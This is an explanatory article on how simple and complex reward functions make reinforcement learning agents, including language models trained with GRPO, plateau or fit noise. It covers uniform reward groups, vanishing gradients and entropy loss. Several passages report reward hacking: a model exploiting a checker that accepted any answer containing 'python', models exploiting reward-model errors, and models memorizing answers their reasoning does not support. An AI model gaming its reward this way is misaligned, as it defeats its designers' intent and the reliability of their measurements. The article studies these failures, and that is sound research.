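# Simple and Complex Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning: Why Agents Plateau or Fit Noise

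## Rewards, returns and what counts as a simple or complex reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a simulated robot or a conversation with a user, and receives a number, called the reward, after each step or at the end of an attempt. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. Small changes to it can decide what the agent learns, or whether it learns at all. Practitioners have a rule of thumb that too simple a reward makes the agent stall and too complex a reward makes it fit noise.

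In supervised learning, someone supplies the right answer for every training example. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) compares to a score in a game. The designer must be able to rate a solution but doesn't need to know how to produce one, so an agent can end up better at the task than its designer. But a score carries much less information than an answer, because an agent that scores 3 does not find out what would have scored 10.

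### A small gridworld

As an example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid three squares wide and three high, and the exit is in the top right. On each turn the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. An attempt ends at the exit or after 20 moves. The move that enters the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. For each square, the agent's policy sets the probability of choosing each of the four directions.

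Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with a discount:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The shortest route has four moves, so with γ = 0.9 the reward of 1 is discounted three times and the return is 0.9³, or 0.729. An agent that needs eight moves gets 0.9⁷, or about 0.478, and an agent that never finds the exit gets 0.

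A large family of algorithms, the policy gradient methods, turns such returns into a better policy. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which makes this change after an attempt:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and η for the size of each update. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes this action more likely. Gₜ is the return from step t onward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first gives the formula without b, in which case a positive return makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With the baseline b, typically an average return, the update makes actions with above-average returns more likely and the others less likely.

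The difference Gₜ − b is the advantage. Suppose the three attempts above form one batch and b is their average return from the start square, about 0.40. The four-move attempt then has an advantage of about +0.33 at that square, the eight-move attempt +0.08 and the failed attempt −0.40. The agent would strongly favor the opening moves of the short route and avoid those of the failed attempt.

Language models learn in the same way, except that they write an answer instead of walking through the grid. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as an answer checker or a unit test assigns the reward. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

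### The task metric and the training reward

In the gridworld, the reward and the goal are the same, but in other tasks they often differ. It helps to distinguish the reward used in training from the task metric, which is the measure of success the designer cares about.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, use a gridworld where the reward function can differ from the task metric. Food is in one corner and water in another, an attempt lasts 200 steps, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function that copies the metric would give 1 on those steps and 0 on all others. For a continuing version of the same task, earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto found that a different set of rewards performed best: −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01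 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty. The metric does not include thirst, but this reward function penalises a hungry agent less when it is not thirsty, because the agent must relieve its thirst before it can eat. It also gives twice as much reward when the agent is fed and thirsty as when it is fed and not thirsty, although the metric counts those steps equally.

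Designers accept this kind of mismatch mainly to speed up learning, since an agent can take very long to learn from success and failure alone. They add terms that reward partial progress, a practice known as shaping. Sutton and Barto advise against this in their standard textbook, writing that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues point out that the book contradicts this advice by giving one of its agents a bonus for exploring. Designers also accept a mismatch because the true metric may take too much computation to evaluate millions of times, so a less demanding but less accurate checker has to replace it during training.

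The best policy under the new reward may no longer be the best policy for the task. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses "invariance" to mean that every policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original one. In Devidze's comparison of design methods, a reward for success alone has invariance but is not informative, while hand-written rewards for subgoals are informative but lack invariance. Roy describes the same conflict between learning efficiently and getting the behavior the designer intended. The rule of thumb about simple and complex rewards is partly a loose version of this trade-off.

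### What "simple" and "complex" can mean

The two words run together at least four properties of a reward function.

A sparse reward is the same almost everywhere and changes only at rare events such as success, while a dense reward varies at most steps. A sparse reward need not be zero between those events. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent turns a crystal toward a target orientation, and the sparse reward is −1 on every step and +100 at the target. The agent receives the −1 whatever it does, so this penalty does not distinguish a good turn from a bad one.

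One way to judge a reward's complexity is to count its terms, since engineers often build a reward as a weighted sum. For the simulated humanoid robots in HumanoidBench, a set of test tasks, *RDA* (2026) lists terms for tracking objects, keeping balance and getting close to the goal. For language models that call software tools, *MUA-RL* (2025) lists rewards for correct format, for naming the right tool and for the share of calls that run successfully.

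Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish how much information a reward gives about good behavior from its density, or how often it is nonzero. Adding a constant to a sparse reward makes it nonzero at every step but gives the agent no more information about which of its actions mattered. Arumugam and colleagues propose measuring the information that actions carry about returns, I(A; Z | S), where A is the action, Z the return that follows and S the state. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left or right with equal probability, and left always leads to a return of 1 and right to a return of 0. The return then identifies the choice, so the measure is one bit. If both directions almost always lead to a return of 0, it is close to zero bits. They call a task information-sparse when this quantity is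 tiny for every policy the agent might start with.

Their claim that the constant changes nothing holds only if attempts have a fixed length. In the three-by-three grid, where reaching the exit ends the attempt, a bonus of 0.2 per move would give a return of about 1.42 for the shortest route and about 1.76 for wandering until time runs out. The reward would be informative, but the agent would learn from it to stay away from the exit.

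*Policy Information Capacity* (2021) introduces a similar measure for whole policies. It measures how much the total reward reveals about which policy produced it, and is high when total rewards differ a lot between policies but little between repeated attempts by the same policy.

The last property is the reward's source. A person can write the reward as a formula, or a model can learn it from data, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's judgments of answers. The taxonomy in *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) has separate entries for dense rewards, sparse and delayed rewards, rewards with several objectives, and learned rewards.

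These properties can vary independently. If the gridworld reward is minus the number of moves the agent still needs to reach the exit, it has only one term but is dense and informative. From the start square, a step up earns −3 and a bump into the wall earns −4. By contrast, a larger grid with a key, a locked door and an exit might give 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 1 for the exit. This reward has three terms but is sparse, since nearly every move earns nothing. In RLHF, the reward is as sparse as possible, with one number at the end of a whole reply, but a large neural network computes that number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes these signals as very sparse but typically very informative, and offers this as one reason RLHF works despite the sparsity.

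Experiments often change several of the properties at once. *RDA* compares a reward of 1 for success with dense rewards that the benchmarks' developers wrote by hand. On HumanoidBench, these dense rewards differ from the success reward in density, number of terms and how much information they provide. If agents trained with the dense reward do better, the result does not show which of these differences is responsible.

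### What counts as a plateau

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the task metric stays flat below a level known to be reachable. If the metric is flat at the highest reachable level, the run has finished. Identifying a plateau therefore requires evidence that the agent could have scored higher, usually from a second run with a better reward.

Researchers use the word "plateau" in slightly different ways. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a point where learning has slowed almost to nothing and is about to speed up again, so a plateau in this sense always ends. If J is performance, its rate of improvement at that point lies between 0 and some small ε, its second derivative is zero and its third is positive. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a run that improves and then settles permanently below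 the level reached by training with an error-free checker. It distinguishes a plateau from a delay, where the run lags behind but eventually reaches a similar level, and from a collapse, where performance falls. A delay and a plateau can look identical if the run is stopped early.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in RLVR, uses "plateau" for cases where the true reward stalls while the training reward keeps rising. A designer who watches only the training reward would see steady progress.

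### Four meanings of "fitting noise"

The phrase comes from supervised learning, where a model with too many adjustable parameters memorizes accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. The analogy is shaky because the rule of thumb is about the complexity of the reward, which is the target, rather than the complexity of the model being fitted to it. A reward with ten terms does not by itself give the agent any more capacity to memorize.

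What people have in mind when they say that an agent "fits noise" is usually one of the following.

| Meaning | Where the error is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error slows learning | In single rewards, whatever the agent did | A checker reverses one verdict in five by chance |
| The agent memorizes wrong labels | In the answer key | The key gives 54 for 7 × 8, and the model learns to answer 54 |
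| The agent exploits a systematic error | In the checker, tied to something the agent can do | A checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word |
| The designer tunes to chance results | In the designer's own experiments | A reward wins with one random seed and loses with the next five |

The distinction between random and systematic error matters most here. Egashira and colleagues define an error as random when, given whether the answer was truly correct, it is independent of both the question and the answer. The agent then cannot change the checker's error rates, so they stay constant through training. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer, and its rate can rise as the agent learns to trigger it. In one of their experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python" to an arithmetic problem, and the model learned to write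 Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. This is reward hacking, which is behavior that raises the reward without achieving what the designer intended. "Noise" is a poor name for it because the error was perfectly predictable.

Purely random error, on the other hand, has no pattern for the agent to fit. It can make good and bad actions harder to tell apart, but Gupta and Joshi conclude that it mostly slows learning.

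Wrong labels fall in between. A mistake in an answer key is systematic by the definition above, because it belongs to one particular question. But the agent does not choose its questions, so it cannot seek the mistake out and can only learn the wrong answer when that question comes up again. Such mistakes can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of exercises in turning plain English into database queries in which 62% had annotation errors. Of the four meanings, this is closest to overfitting in the original sense.

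When a designer tunes a reward to chance results, the agent may still be learning correctly. Booth and colleagues call the broader problem reward function overfitting. Let D₁ be the training setups (particular algorithms, settings and environments) on which the designer tried out rewards, and let D be the wider range of setups that matter. They define a reward r₁ as overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ gives a worse task metric on D₁ but a better one on D. The candidate reward functions correspond to candidate models in supervised learning, and the designer does the fitting by trial and error.

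With the terms separated, researchers can test the rule of thumb by changing only the reward while keeping the task, algorithm and training budget fixed. If the rule holds, simplifying the reward should make the task metric plateau below the level a richer reward reaches, and adding to the reward should eventually make the metric worse because the agent or the designer has fitted errors.

Practitioners' reports only partly fit the rule that simple rewards make agents plateau and complex ones make them fit noise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training language models on a few processors, describes a search agent that plateaued when rewarded only for correctness, which is close to the first half of the rule. A later reward with five components failed through reward hacking rather than fitting noise, and Verma responded by making the reward conditional on a correct answer.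 *MUA-RL* raises the opposite concern, that a complex reward may discourage trial and error and so cause the agent to stall, and it uses a single reward of 1 for completing the task.

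## Why learning stalls when every attempt earns the same reward

If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and a policy gradient method leaves the policy unchanged. With a sparse reward this can happen from the start, because an agent that has never succeeded has only failures to compare.

### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the reward is 1 if all 20 are correct and 0 otherwise. Even an attempt with 19 correct choices earns 0. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and it needs about 727,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Until the first success, every return is 0 and so is the average return, so REINFORCE multiplies every gradient by zero and the agent keeps choosing at random.

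Better exploration helps only a little here. *The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (2023) describes a benchmark built from branching trees with a reward at the end of one path. An agent that never repeated a path would still need about 524,000 attempts on average to find the reward. Punishing every failure with −1 would not help, because the baseline would cancel it.

By contrast, when each correct choice earns a reward of 1/20, two random attempts earn different returns about seven times in eight. The agent can compare those returns and begin to improve with its first batch.

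### Groups with identical rewards

Language models usually start out much better than random, but the same thing can happen within a single GRPO group. For G answers to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so training programs either set the advantages to zero or add a small constant to the denominator, which has the same effect. Eight correct answers also give eight zeros. As *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out, all that remains of the update is the penalty for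 moving away from a reference model, if the designer uses one.

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, and its answers are independent, the probability of such a uniform group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8, the chance that all answers in a group earn the same reward is about 92% at p = 0.01, under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.95. Learning from a binary reward therefore stalls when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time could still become more reliable, but it learns nothing from about two thirds of its groups. Larger groups help only slowly. At p = 0.01, even 64 answers leave a 53% chance that all are wrong. If p is exactly 0 or 1, all answers earn the same reward whatever the group size.

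Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for binary rewards the GRPO update from one prompt, leaving aside clipping and penalties, is exactly

g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here k is the number of correct answers, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and the wrong answers. The bracket points toward the correct answers and away from the wrong ones. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight answers, it is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none are. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds that the gradient is largest at a success rate of one half.

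### How common uniform groups are

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and plugging in a model's average success rate across prompts underestimates the share of uniform groups. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its average is 0.5 and the formula predicts that under 1% of groups of eight will be uniform, although every group is. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that using the average never overestimates this share, because the formula is convex in p. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with four answers per group. The untrained model's accuracy of about 25% would imply 32% uniform groups, but in one logged run, 69% of 800 groups were uniform, most of them with every answer wrong.

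In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) measured the share on two larger problem sets before training. Bay and Yearick calculated it from recorded success rates on 215,608 math problems.

| Measurement | Model and task | Answers per group | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, school math | 4 | 69% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed math | 8 | 44% |
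| Koyluoglu | Qwen3-1.7B, competition math | 8 | 51% |
| Koyluoglu | Qwen3-1.7B, Python programs | 8 | 68% |

These groups would be uniform even with an error-free checker. They are also hard to avoid by sampling more answers. In Koyluoglu's training runs on math, the share of uniform groups fell from 62% with four answers per group to 48%, 37% and 31% with 8, 16 and 32, so each doubling of the number of answers removed only about a fifth of them. Training doesn't remove the problem either, since a model that improves gets more groups entirely right. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents* reports that the share tended to rise during training for agents that operate phone apps.

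Nie and colleagues found that uniform groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, can greatly limit learning. With four answers per group, 200 steps of training raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With eight, it reached 81.7%. Larger groups also give the model more answers to learn from, so this comparison alone does not show that uniform groups caused the difference. But they also kept the groups at four and replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every correct answer had an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. Training on an all-wrong group then makes those answers less likely and shifts probability to others. Accuracy reached 73.8% on average with this change, although single runs varied from 65% to 90%. A version with a weaker signal from uniform groups reached 45.9%.

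### Why the exact gradient vanishes too

So far the trouble could be bad luck in sampling, which enough answers would cure. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that it goes deeper. Let V(x; θ) be the expected reward on prompt x, averaged over every answer the model might give. For rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x; θ) · STD^(2/3)

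L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how much a change in the model's parameters can change the scores it gives to possible next tokens, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. A standard deviation 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 100 times smaller. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish while the model is still doing badly.

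The proof starts from the fact that a constant reward gives zero gradient, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. It then separates the answers whose reward lies within a distance c of the average from the rest. The answers close to the average behave almost as if the reward were constant, so they contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient. The others may have very different rewards, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to STD²/c², and so their contribution to 4Lγ · STD²/c². With c = STD^(2/3), the two limits become 2Lγ · STD^(2/3) and 4Lγ · STD^(2/3), which add up to the theorem's bound of 6Lγ · STD^(2/3).

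To rule out poor exploration as the explanation, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set, so nearly everything the model was likely to choose earned the same −1. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised learning, which shows the model the right label, reached a high reward quickly.

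The usual adjustments did not help much on real text either. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all led to lower rewards. A round of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. Supervised training with only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the steps still led to 96% of that reward.

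### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still give them nearly equal rewards, which slows learning. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 put three answers in the same order as 0, 0.5 and 1, but they vary much less. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that as the variance of the reward falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Training can therefore be slower with a more accurate reward model if its scores vary less.

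Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward so they could measure real progress. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of preference data and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores while keeping their order. After adjusting all of them to a common scale, they trained Pythia three times with each one, for six passes over the prompts. The training algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward lead to small updates.

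The five learned models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly, with reward variances from 0.314 to 0.630. The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. With only six reward models, these correlations are rough, but they are consistent with the theorem.

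The advantage of an inaccurate reward model may not last. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall because the language model begins to exploit the reward model's errors. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest reward variance was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

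Reward variance also depends on the agent. The same reward model can clearly separate one language model's answers and give nearly equal scores to another's. In the second experiment, the best reward model changed with the language model being trained. It is therefore impossible to tell from a reward's formula alone whether it is too simple for learning. A binary reward can vary a lot on a problem the agent solves half the time, while a detailed score can be almost constant over the answers the agent gives.

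### Learning Dota from wins and losses

An agent can learn a complicated game from a very simple reward. OpenAI (2018) trained an agent to play one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a strategy video game, with a reward only for winning or losing. OpenAI's usual shaped reward also included points for kills and for landing the final blow on enemy units. Training was about ten times slower than with the shaped reward and partly plateaued in the middle. The agent reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating scale for players, while OpenAI's best one-on-one agent had reached 90 with the shaped reward.

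Still, 70 was the level of semi-professional players. Self-play probably explains why such a sparse reward worked. The agent trained against itself, so each game had a winner and a loser, and even two beginners earned different rewards. The agent with 20 choices to get right has no such opponent. OpenAI described only one experiment of this kind and compared it with its best agent, so the 20-point gap may not be due to the reward alone.

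### Remedies and what they cost

Partial credit makes identical rewards rare. Koyluoglu also trained an agent to write financial research reports, and a language model graded each report by the share of listed criteria it met. All reports earned the same score in only 1.1% of 352 groups. Scores within a group differed little, however, with a standard deviation of 0.07 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.11 to 0.13 on the others. For programming, Koyluoglu suggests rewarding the fraction of unit tests passed, as long as wrong programs usually pass few of them.

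*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that rewarding an agent more often during a task could lower its success rate. The designer also has to prevent the agent from collecting partial credit without finishing the task. Safeguards include potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy, and switching from dense to sparse rewards during training.

A second remedy keeps the binary reward but discards the uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and university partners, calls this dynamic sampling. The program generates answers to a batch of prompts, drops every prompt with only correct or only wrong answers, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. When the developers added it to a version of GRPO that already had several other improvements, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 42 to 50.

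Dynamic sampling discards some answers, so it has to generate more. It generated 2.1 times as many in Koyluoglu's experiments and 3.5 times as many in a simulation by Bay and Yearick. The loss in time can be smaller, because the longest answers often determine how long generation takes, and *DAPO* reports reaching the same score sooner. Dynamic sampling also changes which problems the model practices. With eight answers per group, a problem with a 1% success rate passes the filter only about once in 13 draws. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the method for steering training toward problems of medium difficulty and away from those at the edge of the model's ability.

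The third option is to choose, before generating answers, problems that the model sometimes solves. The simplest version tests the untrained model once and removes every problem it always or never solves. Koyluoglu's adaptive version sorts problems into difficulty levels by the untrained model's success rate, tracks which levels currently produce the most varied rewards, and draws most of the training problems from those levels. Koyluoglu compared these methods on competition math, using eight problems per step and eight answers per problem. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

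| How the program chose problems | Accuracy after training | Answers generated per step | Uniform groups in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2% | 64 | 46% |
| One filter before training | 41.2% | 64 | 18% |
| Adaptive choice | 42.3% | 64 | 11% |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 137 | 0% |

Each accuracy is an average of two runs, and single runs typically vary by about 0.8 points, so the last two methods are tied. The saving doesn't count the work of measuring the difficulty of the whole set, which took about 304,000 answers, while a training run of this size generates 16,000. There is a net saving only if many runs share the measurements or if a rougher estimate is good enough.

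Removing uniform groups does not guarantee better results, either. Koyluoglu repeated the comparison of random and adaptive choice with ten combinations of problems per step and answers per problem, and the share of uniform groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. With four problems and 32 answers each, adaptive choice removed 96% of uniform groups and gained 0.9 points. With 32 problems and four answers each, it removed 57% and gained 2.1 points. Steps that mixed several difficulty levels went with larger gains, so a model may need varied problems as well as varied rewards, although deliberately increasing the mixture helped less than this pattern would suggest.

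### Problems the agent never solves

Filtering and selection leave out the problems with a success rate of zero, which made up 34% of Koyluoglu's math set. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a puzzle. Ten paths of ten nodes each lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the path to a given end. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the right path with plain reinforcement learning, as expected, nor with three methods meant for sparse rewards.

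Two of the three methods were meant to provide dense rewards. They score each step of a solution by completing the solution many times from that point and counting how often the result is correct. If no completion succeeds, every step gets the same score, and the dense reward is as uniform as the sparse one. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to complete the solutions, which produced nonzero signals for about half of the steps or more. Despite the more varied rewards, the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the one in training.

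The model did learn to solve the hard puzzles when half of the training set consisted of easier ones, with five paths of five nodes. The reward and the algorithm stayed the same. The choice of easy puzzles mattered. With two paths of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With five paths of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections without searching. In both cases the training reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the set and none of the hard half.

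## Plateaus from what the reward leaves out, and plateaus with other causes

An agent can receive varied rewards in every batch and still stop improving at the task because the reward omits something the designer cares about. Suppose two agents take a test of 100 questions with five options each, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Agent A works out 60 answers and replies "I don't know" to the other 40. Agent B works out 50 and guesses the other 50, getting ten right and 40 wrong. Both receive a total reward of 60. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the task metric is 60 for A but only 20 for B.

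Training on this reward would also make A worse. When A can't work out an answer, "I don't know" scores 0 and a guess averages 0.2, so A learns to guess. Its reward rises to 68, while the metric falls to 36 because 32 of the 40 guesses are wrong. If the reward subtracted 1 point for each wrong answer, a guess would average −0.6 and A would keep answering "I don't know".

A reward based only on the final answer also fails to measure the reasoning behind it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several language models on just eight math problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps. By then it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and it gained nothing more. A small Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 steps and gained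 29.7 points. Models that reached the maximum quickly often gave correct answers that their written steps did not support, which suggests that they had memorized the answers. The Llama models' outputs were more varied than the Qwen models', so a lack of exploration does not explain the difference. The reward alone does not explain it either, since a Llama model did generalize from the same kind of reward after supervised training on written-out reasoning.

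### When the omitted attributes get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes omissions from the reward with a mathematical model. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer can include only some attributes in the reward, and the agent gradually changes the world to maximize this reward.

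In their example, the designer of a content recommendation service cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the agent raises the two rewarded attributes equally.

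| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the rewarded attributes take few resources to improve. At the start, giving up a little well-being frees enough resources for about seven times as much revenue. When both are at 5, the exchange is one for one. Beyond that point, each gain in revenue is worth less than the well-being given up for it, so utility falls, while the reward rises throughout.

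Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum, since otherwise the agent could give up a bit more of it for a higher reward. The second result applies to worlds where any extreme change is either impossible or bad for people. Formally, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. In such a world, utility ends below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the designer picks for the reward.

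Utility levels off instead only if something stops the agent from using up the omitted attributes. If diversity and well-being stay fixed at 7, revenue and engagement cannot both rise above 1, and utility stays at 16 although 20 is possible. An omission therefore tends to cause a plateau when the agent cannot change the omitted attribute, and a rise followed by a fall when that attribute competes with the rewarded ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer can reach the best state by revising the reward at regular intervals while the agent leaves all unrewarded attributes unchanged. They concede that this restraint is hard to build into a real system.

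### Learning one thing at a time

Plateaus also occur with rewards that omit nothing. Schaul and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that faces two situations and has two actions, and earns 1 for the action that matches the situation. J₁ and J₂ are its probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation. The policy has separate parameters for the two situations and one shared parameter, a general preference for the first action over the second. Learning to choose the first action in situation 1 therefore also makes it more likely in situation 2, where it is wrong. When the agent follows the exact gradient,

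dJ₁/dt = 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same equation with the numbers swapped. The subtracted term is the interference between the two situations. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ grows at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ shrinks at a rate of 0.006. The agent masters situation 1 and gets slightly worse at situation 2. By the time J₁ is 0.99 and J₂ is 0.01, total performance improves about 640 times more slowly than it would with both at 0.5. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference, after the shape of the learning paths in their diagram.

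The slowdown requires both interference and an agent that learns from its own actions. The agent rarely tries the right action in situation 2, so it rarely sees the reward for it. Supervised learning has no such plateau because the agent is shown the right action even if it would rarely choose it. The plateaus also disappeared when each situation had its own network, or when the agent collected experience by acting at random. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Schaul and colleagues argue that games with many rooms or levels are likely to have similar plateaus, although their demonstration uses very small problems.

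### Loss of entropy

Training can also plateau because the policy stops producing varied actions. The usual measure of this variety is entropy, H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many choices. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06.

In RLVR, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy usually drops sharply early in training, and that performance then levels off. They fitted the relation

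R = −a · e^H + b

where R is the test score and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. When the entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. Across eleven models, the first 200 updates made up about a twelfth of training but accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. From the first 36 updates, Cui and colleagues could predict the scores over the next 200 to within about 1%.

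The cause is which tokens, or pieces of words, the training reinforces. The update concentrates the policy further when an already likely token has a positive advantage, and spreads it out when an unlikely token does. The first case is much more common because a model samples its likely tokens most often. Cui and colleagues therefore designed a method, KL-Cov, that restrains the updates on the small share of tokens that narrow the policy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide in an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven math benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 38.6 to 40.6. The reward stayed the same, so it had not caused the lower scores.

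Later evidence weakens the link between entropy and performance. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen models with six algorithms and the same binary reward. One algorithm brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models still scored 61% and 71% on MATH-500. Among the runs of the smaller model, the one with the best average accuracy had one of the lowest entropies. They ran each combination of model and algorithm only once, so small differences in score mean little, but the fitted law would not predict this pattern.

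Yu and colleagues explain this by separating the entropy of correct answers from that of wrong ones. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models they compared, so a model can lose entropy by making fewer mistakes. It is more worrying when a model loses variety in its correct methods, and this had happened to some degree in every trained model where they could measure it. Verma likewise reports runs in which low entropy accompanied useful improvement, and advises interpreting entropy alongside validation scores.

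Entropy can change for reasons unrelated to the reward. Many algorithms clip their updates to limit how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping can raise or lower entropy even when the rewards are random.

### Does training only sharpen the base model?

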